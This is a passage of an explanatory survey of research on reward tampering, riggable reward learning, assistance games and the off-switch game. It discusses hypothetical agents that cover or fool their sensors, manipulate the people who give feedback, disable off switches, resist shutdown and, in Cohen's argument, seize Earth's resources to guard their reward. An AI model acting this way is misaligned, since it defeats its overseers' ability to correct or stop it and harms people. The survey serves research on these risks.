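The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, so the agent never gets to use what it learns, which hides a possible problem. If the chess program's prior had been half and half, a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 would pass the test even after a loss, since both readings would still be equally likely. The swap wouldn't affect the value of that one action, but over many games the program would draw the wrong conclusion from every loss and might start losing on purpose. Everitt and Hutter expect that an agent that gains nothing by tampering won't do it, because tampering usually takes effort. They leave longer sequences of actions as an open problem.

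An agent that maximised the theorem's final formula directly, with no restriction on its actions, would never learn if $C(u)$ were fixed. If $C(u)$ changed with experience, the agent's goal would change slightly at each step, and it would always have a reason to stop its later selves from changing goals. In the extreme case it would remove its own ability to learn. The restricted agent is meant to avoid this by valuing its actions according to the beliefs it will have later, as Dewey's agent does.

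The designers also need a prior $C(u)$ that agrees with $B$ whenever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving it from a few states in which the designers are sure the sensor works. In the chess example, one state is enough. After a loss with a working sensor, the program expects to see −1 with probability 2/3, so $u_1$ must have probability 2/3. The neutral position would not help, because both functions give 0 there. In general, the number of such states must be at least the number of utility functions divided by the number of reward levels. The simulation had ten functions and seven levels, and two well-chosen states were enough.

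A mistake at this stage would defeat the scheme. Suppose the designers took their sample from a loss in which the sensor was stuck at 1. The program would predict a reading of 1 every time, and the calculation would give $u_2$ a probability of 1. Losing with a stuck sensor would then pass the consistency test.

The calculation also requires some prior over the chosen utility functions to match the agent's predictions, and there may be no such prior if the chosen functions leave out what people actually want. The condition also requires exact equality in every state that has any chance of occurring. If a cleaning robot thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a towel will fall on the camera while it mops, and the covered camera would always report a clean floor, mopping fails the test. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one permitted action exists, and they don't know how much of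 the result would still hold if the equality were only approximate.

The last assumption concerns the utility functions themselves, some of which favour a stuck sensor. In a second appendix, Everitt and Hutter describe one, $u^{\text{RL}}(s) = d_s(u'(s))$, where $u'$ is some ordinary way of scoring the world. An agent that learned this function would tamper because it had concluded that its principal wanted a high reading. The function also fits every reward the agent could see, so rewards alone can't rule it out.

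The consistency condition gives some protection even here. If the agent still gives some weight to a function that scores a dirty room at 0, it isn't certain that the room's true utility is 1. The condition therefore rules out covering the lens if that would make the sensor certain to read 1. But if all of the agent's candidate functions score the sensor's output, the condition doesn't rule out covering the lens.

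As with a known utility function, this motive disappears if none of the candidate utility functions depends on the state of the sensor. If the sensor can change a state's utility by at most $\epsilon$, it can change the value of an action by at most $\epsilon$. Everitt and Hutter suggest functions that apply the same small calculation to every part of the agent's representation of the world and add up the results. The sensor is a small part of the world, so it would contribute little to the total. This works only if the representation is laid out roughly as the world is and people care about all parts of the world about equally, which isn't true of someone who wants one particular room cleaned.

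All of these results are about agents that update their beliefs perfectly. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) argue that agents have an incentive to come closer to this ideal as they become more intelligent. But Everitt and Hutter also warn against reading too much into such results for agents built from neural networks, which update imperfectly.

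### Rigging and influencing what one learns

An agent can also control what it learns without touching a sensor, if it can affect the people who provide the evidence. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives the example of a bot that guards the private section of an online forum. The bot is rewarded for admitting users who have a right to enter, and it identifies them by whether they know a password. This works as intended if the bot can only ask for the password, but if it can send any message, it earns the most reward by telling everyone the password and then letting them in.

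Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that would prevent this. They describe a learning process by the probability $P(R \mid h)$ that it gives to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$. A reward function here scores whole histories, so it plays the same role as $u$. The process is unriggable if the agent can't change what it expects to learn. Formally, the average reward function

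$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, and this must remain true from any point in the history onward. The process is uninfluenceable, which is a stronger requirement, if the correct reward function depends only on which environment $\mu$ the agent is in, so that learning about $R$ consists of learning about $\mu$:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

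The main example is a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Being a banker is easy and gives a reward of 10, while being a doctor is hard and gives a reward of 1. The child uses the same procedure in every case, but the type of process depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

| What the child expects | What the choice of parent can change | Type of process |
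|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely from each | The answer in a particular case, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The career | Riggable |

With the last set of expectations, the child is choosing a career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that brings $10 - 1 = 9$ and asking the father would bring only 1. Yet asking the mother is worse by both the banker's standard (9 instead of 10) and the doctor's (0 instead of 1). Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse by every standard it might learn. They also show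 that for any riggable process, some reassignment of the payoffs would lead the agent to make such a choice.

They also trained agents on a small grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step reduced the total reward by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", one agent walked over to hear her say it and then came back for the money, for a total of 9.5. Another, which treated her answer as settled, went straight to the money and got 9.9.

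When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided both. Without asking, it gave each career a probability of one half, so it took the money and credited itself with 4.9. By the standard either parent would have given it, it scored −0.1, and it would have scored 0.9 by going straight to the stethoscope. This is the Cake or Death problem again, in an agent that learned by trial and error to avoid asking.

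Even an unriggable process allows some manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. By default it will want its own side to win, but before the toss it can choose to want the other side to win instead. Either way, the probability that it ends up wanting white to win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program will choose to want the other side to win, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

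Armstrong had already found the same gap in the simple form of conservation of expected ethics. Suppose the agent in Cake or Death will soon find out which option is easy (it can make three) and which is hard (it can make only one). A reliable source offers to tell it whether the easy or the hard option is right, and the agent expects to hear "the hard one". Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, so the condition holds. But listening would lower the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids the source.

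Armstrong's remedy is to require that conservation hold given any fact, not just overall. For example, given that cake is hard to make, listening must not change the expected probability that cake is right. The chess program fails this test too, because if the coin lands heads, the swap reduces the probability that it wants white to win from 1 to 0. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that passes, and suspected the requirement might be too strong to be useful.

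Commenting on Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey suggests an analogy with medical treatment. In an unriggable process, the agent's actions have no average effect on what it learns, like a drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally. In an uninfluenceable process, the agent's actions have no effect in any individual case.

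Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the facts the agent is then learning about can be odd. In one solution for the child whose parents answer independently, the correct reward function when both parents would say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's.

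Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including, in the child's case, exactly what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

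## How can an agent learn its target from feedback that may be wrong?

If an agent knows that its sensor can fail, a high score is evidence about the sensor as well as about the agent's own work. Suppose a robot's camera scores the floor out of 10. A working camera gives a 10 only when the floor is spotless, which the robot manages one time in twenty, and the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that the camera is stuck at 10. After it sees its first 10, the probability that the camera is stuck becomes

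$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.17$$

A second 10 in a row raises this to 80%, and a third to 99%. If the robot got floors spotless nine times in ten, three 10s in a row would raise it only to 1.4%.

The robot can also ask its owner. Suppose the owner looks at the floor after the second 10, and judges floors correctly 90% of the time. If the owner says the floor isn't spotless, the probability that the camera is stuck rises from 80% to 97%. If the owner says it is spotless, the probability falls to 39%.

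These answers depend on the robot's initial beliefs about how often it succeeds and how often cameras stick. An agent with no such beliefs can't tell whether it succeeded or its sensor is broken.

### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, make this precise. In their corrupt reward Markov decision process, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which reflects what the designers want. The agent sees only

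$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where $C_s$ does the same job as the delusion function $d_s$ in Everitt and Hutter's model. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, $C_s$ turns every reward into 1.

They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the environments it might be in. They prove a no-free-lunch theorem, which states that if every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

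The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which the true reward is $1 - \dot R(s)$ and the corruption differs so that the agent sees the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add to 1 at every step. If the household robot distrusts the shower and bakes cakes instead, it may be in the world where the cake reward is corrupt and the shower reward is right.

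To avoid the theorem's result, the designers have to rule out some kinds of corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that certain states are safe, such as the laboratory where the designers have checked the sensors, and that at most $q$ of the other states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have a high true reward.

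Even this isn't enough for an agent that learns about each state only by visiting it. Everitt and colleagues construct easy environments in which an approval-seeking agent and a target-seeking agent both have a regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, each agent loses 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step. The target-seeking agent settles in the state whose reading best suggests a high true reward, but it never finds out which states are corrupt, so it may have settled in one of them.

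This is a worst case, in which the corrupt states are the ones the agent most prefers. An agent can protect itself by choosing at random among the states with high readings. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, choosing this way limits the regret to about 0.06 per step in the same easy environments.

### Feedback from outside the state

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so its only evidence about the shower comes from a sensor that is in the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. The owner who looks at the floor is a simple example, because whatever jammed the camera doesn't affect the owner's eyes.

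Suppose the robot can be in the kitchen or the shower, each worth either 0 or 1, and it knows that at most one of these places corrupts what it observes. With ordinary feedback, it sees a 0 in the kitchen and a 1 in the shower. Either reading could be wrong, but not both, so the robot can rule out only one of the four possibilities, that the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0.

Now suppose the agent is told in both places that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1. These values could be wrong only if both places were corrupt, so they must be right. In general, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, at most $q$ of the reports can be false, so a majority vote gives the right answer.

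The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is hearing about. This suits a faulty sensor better than a mistaken person. An owner who wrongly thinks bleach is good for wooden floors will say so in every room, and a majority vote won't help. (A training method called decoupled approval uses a related idea, asking for feedback on actions other than the one the agent takes.)

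### A person who knows the target

People's actions are also evidence of what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot shouldn't simply adopt the reward function it infers. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

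They therefore model the situation as a game between a person and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, the person's action, the robot's action and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot is target-seeking by construction and uses the person's actions as evidence about the target.

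The person has a reason to teach the robot because they share a reward. In one example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. At first the robot considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to act this way would infer that $\theta$ is below 0.5, use the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot infers that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The best policy is to make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

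Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, where demonstrations designed to teach helped the robot more than demonstrations that simply collected the most reward.

A robot in this game gets no reward reading that could be faked, but it can still misread the person. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states. In one of them, the robot always sees the person trying to stay, whatever the person is really doing. The robot can't tell from anything it observes whether the person likes that state or its own perception fails there. If it thinks faulty perception is less likely, it will stay there for good. This example is more contrived than the ones for ordinary reinforcement learning, so Everitt and colleagues think these robots may be less vulnerable.

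Assistance games are also hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier work used small grids and about ten or fewer possible values of $\theta$, while its method handles an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible values. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds, each running their own algorithm. Over $T$ rounds, their total shortfall against about 63% of the best achievable total grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$.

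### A written reward as evidence

When designers write down a reward function, they usually have particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a destination quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she writes nothing about lava, and a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive straight through it.

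Their method treats Alice's reward $\tilde r$ as a clue to the reward she really has in mind, $r^*$. It assumes that she is likely to write $\tilde r$ if it leads to good behaviour in her training environment, $\tilde M$:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[r^*(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the path the robot takes in $\tilde M$ when it pursues $\tilde r$, and $\beta$ is how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. There is no lava in $\tilde M$, so a true reward that punishes lava explains her choice just as well as one that ignores it. The robot remains uncertain about lava but becomes fairly sure about grass.

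The robot must also plan cautiously. Suppose it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would drive through lava to save a few steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of possible rewards and plan for the worst of them.

They tested this on simulated maps where 5% of the cells were lava, which the training maps did not contain. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no category for lava and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. All the methods did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted every cell into a familiar type, because the classifier could mistake lava for the destination.

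Such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. The method works only if the robot's set of possible rewards includes something close to the true reward.

### Any feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these kinds of evidence alike. Whenever people give feedback, they choose one option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into something the robot might do, and people tend to choose options that translate into better behaviour:

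$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

A high $\beta$ describes someone who nearly always picks the best option, and $\beta = 0$ describes someone who picks at random.

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two paths | Either path | The chosen path is better |
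| Switching the robot off | Off, or doing nothing | Stopping here is better than carrying on |
| Reward or punishment | Either | The robot did better, or worse, than the person expected |
| Writing a reward function | Any reward the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in training is good |
| The state of the house when the robot arrives | Any other state the residents could have left it in | The residents had reasons to leave it this way |

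Suppose a robot's plan is worth either 2 or −2 to its owner, with equal probability, and stopping is worth 0. The owner switches the robot off. How strongly this suggests that the plan was bad depends on $\beta$, which measures how reliable the robot thinks its owner is. The robot should now be 88% sure that the plan was bad if $\beta = 1$, but only 55% sure if $\beta = 0.1$, which is barely more than the 50% it started with.

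The row on reward and punishment differs most from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent would treat a "+1" as an amount to collect. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish relative to what they expected. Someone may therefore praise a clumsy beginner and say nothing to an expert for equally good work. The type of feedback is also informative, because someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it or explain what was wrong.

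### The off-switch game

A robot that wants what its owner wants has a reason to leave its off switch alone if being switched off is evidence that its plan was bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

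| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Letting the person decide is worth 4 more than acting at once, because it avoids a loss of 10 in the 40% of cases where the plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a fully rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

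The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the plan is good with probability $p$ and the robot leans towards acting, deferring is worth $10(1-p)$ more than acting. This difference is only 0.1 at $p = 0.99$, and zero if the robot is certain.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth $10(p - e)$ and acting is worth $10(2p - 1)$, so the robot defers only if $e$ is below $1 - p$, meaning the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. At $p = 0.6$ it defers to someone who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but at $p = 0.99$ the limit is 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

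Later versions of the game confirm that a robot's uncertainty matters but isn't always enough to make it defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is partly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the robot each see only part of the situation. The robot may then disable the switch, and giving the person more information can make the robot defer less.

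### What happens when the agent has finished learning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long doubted that uncertainty about what people want will keep an agent correctable. The essay *updated deference* argues that the off-switch game omits the robot's option to keep control of its switch, learn what the person wants by watching them, and then pursue that without further interference.

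Suppose that whenever the plan in the example is bad, some other plan is worth 5. A robot that first learned which plan was right and then acted would expect $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 = 8$, compared with 6 for letting the person switch it off. If the robot can foresee that it will later know enough to act alone, it has a reason to resist being switched off now, even before it has finished learning.

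If the robot learns correctly, the person also gets 8 instead of 6. But it may learn the wrong thing and stop accepting correction. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an imaginary AI that is sure people want the universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them their favourite colour, kills them, and makes red paperclips. The AI was willing to learn, but it could not learn the right goal because it only considered goals that involved filling the universe with paperclips.

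The essay also reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the creators of assistance games. Russell replied that an AI would end up certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every better possibility a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously and ask permission. People might object even to the AI continuing to observe, so it would have reason to ask about that too, unless observing were sure to be harmless. Even if the AI's final answer were very slightly wrong, people might still do far better than on their own.

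Yudkowsky answered that an AI could stop deferring before it became certain, as long as it expected that further evidence wouldn't be worth gathering. He also thinks that any learning rule anyone can now state would end up far from what people value. The essay concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about whether an agent's model of human values could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. If it could, the off-switch theorem doesn't help, because it assumes the robot's beliefs are sound.

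Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a single programming error can make a robot ignore an order to shut down. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the robot believes the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$. The faulty robot therefore values the risky action at 2 or 54, both better than 1. It ignores the order because the order can only give it information about $\theta$, and it prefers the risky action for either value of $\theta$.

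When $\theta$ is really 1, the person loses 50. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so they lose on average whatever they do.

Carey's first remedy is to hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The person can then ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average, but it fails if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the button works. Carey also tries giving the robot, when it shuts down, the reward it would otherwise have expected. Whether this works depends on whether avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse or slightly better off.

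*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows more broadly that no single reward can make an agent meet a standard list of conditions for accepting correction in every setting. It instead proposes several separate rewards, with the safety rewards taking priority over the task reward.

### Errors in the model of the person

Each of these methods needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Jeon and colleagues warn that if this model is wrong, a robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. Similarly, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that a robot that expects people to be teaching it may be more easily misled when they aren't.

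*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game lets a robot be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. People often want different things at different times, or want things without wanting their consequences. Russell replied to a related criticism by arguing that a rule for finding out what people want can be much easier to write than a description of what they want, just as it is easier to write a procedure for square roots than to guess the square root of a very long number. That is a good reason to look for such a rule, but it doesn't show that the rules proposed so far are right.

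A common mistake is to assume that people want something for its own sake when they want it as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

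Even slightly confusing a means with an end can be disastrous. Suppose an agent starts in an ordinary state worth 0, which takes about 100 steps to leave. It then passes through a stepping stone worth −1 and reaches a goal worth 100, after which it returns to the start. A full trip takes about 102 steps and earns about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the agent's learned reward function is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 5, because people value getting there. Under this function, the full trip earns about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, and people get −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

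A standard way to learn rewards from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour can produce this error. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in each clip, but they also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps and there is enough data, the method learns how promising each state is, not how good it is in itself.

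An agent that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback made a similar error. It had to cross a ladder to reach a key, but its learned reward function was high near the top of the ladder, so it climbed up and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the same error could make an agent resist being switched off, even if its owner's only goal were to switch it off. The agent would learn to value the steps that lead to shutdown, and it could keep collecting reward for those steps only while it stayed on.

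## Can feedback ever prove that the signal is not the target?

An agent that learns its target from feedback must start with some hypotheses about what the feedback indicates. One hypothesis is that people want the feedback itself, so that a high reading is itself success. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that "no observation can refute that". They also argue that a very capable agent is likely to conclude that the feedback is its target and take control of its own reward.

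### The box and the camera

Their main example is a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and a program passes it to the agent as reward. Nobody could build such a box, but imagining one rules out the usual explanation for reward hacking, that the designers chose a poor measure.

The agent doesn't know how the world works, so it must learn what its rewards depend on. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses the agent might consider. The box hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, and both hypotheses fit every past reward.

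More rewards of this kind don't help. Let $q$ be the agent's probability for the camera hypothesis, and suppose that both hypotheses give the next reward the same probability $p$. After seeing it, the agent's probability for the camera hypothesis is

$$\frac{qp}{qp + (1-q)p} = q$$

To separate the hypotheses, the agent has to make the number the camera reads differ from the number on the box. Suppose the box shows 0.3 and the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The agent gets a reward of 1. The box hypothesis predicted 0.3, so the agent discards it. The experiment can't favor the box hypothesis, because the number on the box reaches the agent only through the camera.

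The agent now has a reason to keep a 1 in front of the camera and to stop anyone from removing it. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen describes a version in which the camera detects smiles and the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the camera.

Cohen doesn't expect an agent to stop at the photograph, because people would notice and switch it off, which would end its rewards. He thinks an agent too weak to prevent this would gain little by tampering openly. A much stronger agent could guard its camera against people, and then against comets. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that such an agent would want all the usable energy on Earth, leaving people none to live on, because more energy can always make the camera slightly safer.

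### Six assumptions

Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, states and defends the six assumptions behind this conclusion.

| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do | The agent thinks of the camera hypothesis, since people can |
| 2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | It runs a test if the test is worth running |
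| 3. It probably has no large bias against the camera hypothesis | The hypothesis is likely enough to be worth testing |
| 4. A test costs little, whichever hypothesis is true | The test is worth running |
| 5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it | Some plan would give the agent lasting control of its reward |
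| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game, if winning is possible | People fail to stop the plan |

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead the agent to run the test and adopt the camera hypothesis, which gives it a motive to tamper. Assumptions 5 and 6 concern whether it succeeds against human opposition. Cohen later noticed that the argument also requires a test to be possible. He treats an impossible test as one with infinite cost, so assumption 4 covers this requirement.

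Cohen puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at 39% or more, using deliberately optimistic estimates. One of them is a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without regard to this argument would happen to break at least one of its assumptions. These figures are his personal judgements and don't follow from the argument.

### A robot that is unsure what its readings mean

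Suppose the cleaning robot gives probability $q$ to the hypothesis that the camera's reading is itself the target, and $1-q$ to the hypothesis that the target is a clean floor. Cleaning works 90% of the time, so its expected value is 0.9 under either hypothesis. Hanging the picture is worth 1 if the reading is the target and 0 if it isn't, so its expected value is $q$. If the robot chooses only once, it hangs the picture only if $q$ is above 0.9.

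A robot that cares partly about the reading and partly about the floor has the same threshold. But its motives stay as they are, while $q$ is a belief, which a robot that is unsure of its target may try to improve by experiment.

Now suppose the room gets dirty again every day and the robot will work for $N$ days. Like the agent with the box, it expects a reward to settle the question. If it hangs the picture on the first day and gets a 1, it will conclude that the reading is the target and hang the picture every day. If it gets a 0, it will have lost a day's work and will clean from then on. It therefore expects a total of

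$$qN + (1-q)\times 0.9\,(N-1)$$

compared with $0.9N$ for cleaning every day. The experiment is worth making if

$$q > \frac{9}{N+9}$$

This gives 0.9 again for one day and about 0.08 for 100 days. The robot would bear the loss from the experiment once, but it could collect the extra reward every day afterwards.

A test with a smaller loss lowers the threshold further. Suppose the robot can briefly cover the lens before starting work and see what happens to its reward, losing only 0.02. If the reading is the target, the robot gains 0.1 a day, so the test is worth making if $q$ is above $0.2/N$. The threshold also falls if honest work earns little reward, because the robot then gains more by tampering. The table gives the lowest $q$ at which the robot would experiment.

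| Situation | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning works 99% of the time, and a test takes a day | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Cleaning works 90% of the time, and a test takes a day | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| Cleaning works 50% of the time, and a test takes a day | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Cleaning works 90% of the time, and a test costs 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

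The picture always produces a 1, so the experiment has only one possible result, though the robot doesn't know this. If a robot thinks there is a 1% chance that the reading is the target, and can test this over 100 days without giving up much, it will therefore end up certain that the reading is the target.

### Does a capable agent have to think about reward?

The calculation assumes that the robot has hypotheses about its reward. Turner's trash-collecting robot, which has only learned routines, may have none.

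Cohen accepts that an agent can collect a lot of reward without trying to, as a chess program does when it just tries to win. His argument is about agents that must learn what counts as success as they work. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game guessing what raises the score and testing its guesses, then act on the best one. Cohen says this amounts to deliberately optimising reward, whatever one calls it. He then argues that an agent that has found this strategy useful in new games should at least consider it elsewhere, and would discover that it works there too.

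A user's casual remarks can serve as feedback, just as an official reward can. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen discusses a chatbot that learns what its user wants partly from remarks such as "perfect, that's great". If the chatbot treats those words as the measure of success, it has a reason to control what its microphone picks up.

This is a good argument that some tasks require an agent to reason about feedback, but a weaker one about agents in general. Many systems receive no reward after deployment, and Cohen grants that an agent trained on a narrow task may never need to ask where its reward comes from. His further claim, that the strategy would spread from new games to other tasks, depends on which strategies training produces, not only on which would score well.

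### What the experiment is evidence of

A person playing a new video game also experiments to find out what raises the score. They may do it because they enjoy competing, and a score they got by editing the game's memory might mean nothing to them. They are learning how to get something they already wanted, and this kind of learning needn't change what an agent ultimately wants.

Cohen has replied that we don't need to know an agent's deeper reasons to predict its behaviour. If it adjusts its idea of success to fit the rewards it sees, and then pursues success, it will act as the argument describes. That is true, but when a cheat raises the score, a player who rejects cheating concludes that the score can be wrong instead of adjusting their idea of success to fit it.

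The same disagreement can arise over the robot's picture. Suppose the robot hangs it in front of a dirty room and gets a 1. Whether this counts against the clean-floor hypothesis depends on what that hypothesis predicted.

| Version of the clean-floor hypothesis | Predicted reward | Effect of seeing a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| My reward will match the state of the floor | 0 | Refutes it |
| People want a clean floor, and the camera reports whatever is in front of it | 1 | None |

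Cohen and colleagues' argument uses the version in the top row. Cohen treats "the agent believes that reward comes from winning at chess" and "the agent wants to win at chess" as meaning the same thing. If wanting is a belief about where reward comes from, an experiment on the source of reward can change what the agent wants. The agents that Everitt and colleagues designed for corrupt rewards are closer to the bottom row. They distinguish the true reward from the observed one, so they would learn from the picture only that pictures fool cameras.

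With the bottom version, feedback can neither raise nor lower $q$. The hypothesis that people want high readings predicts the same readings as the alternative, with or without a picture, so $q$ stays at the robot's prior for as long as readings are its only evidence.

A robot in this position can't settle the question by experiment, so a longer working life makes no difference. If it must choose between cleaning and hanging the picture, its threshold stays at 0.9 every day. But it may be able to do both. Cleaning the floor and then hanging the picture is worth

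$$q \times 1 + (1-q)\times 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1q$$

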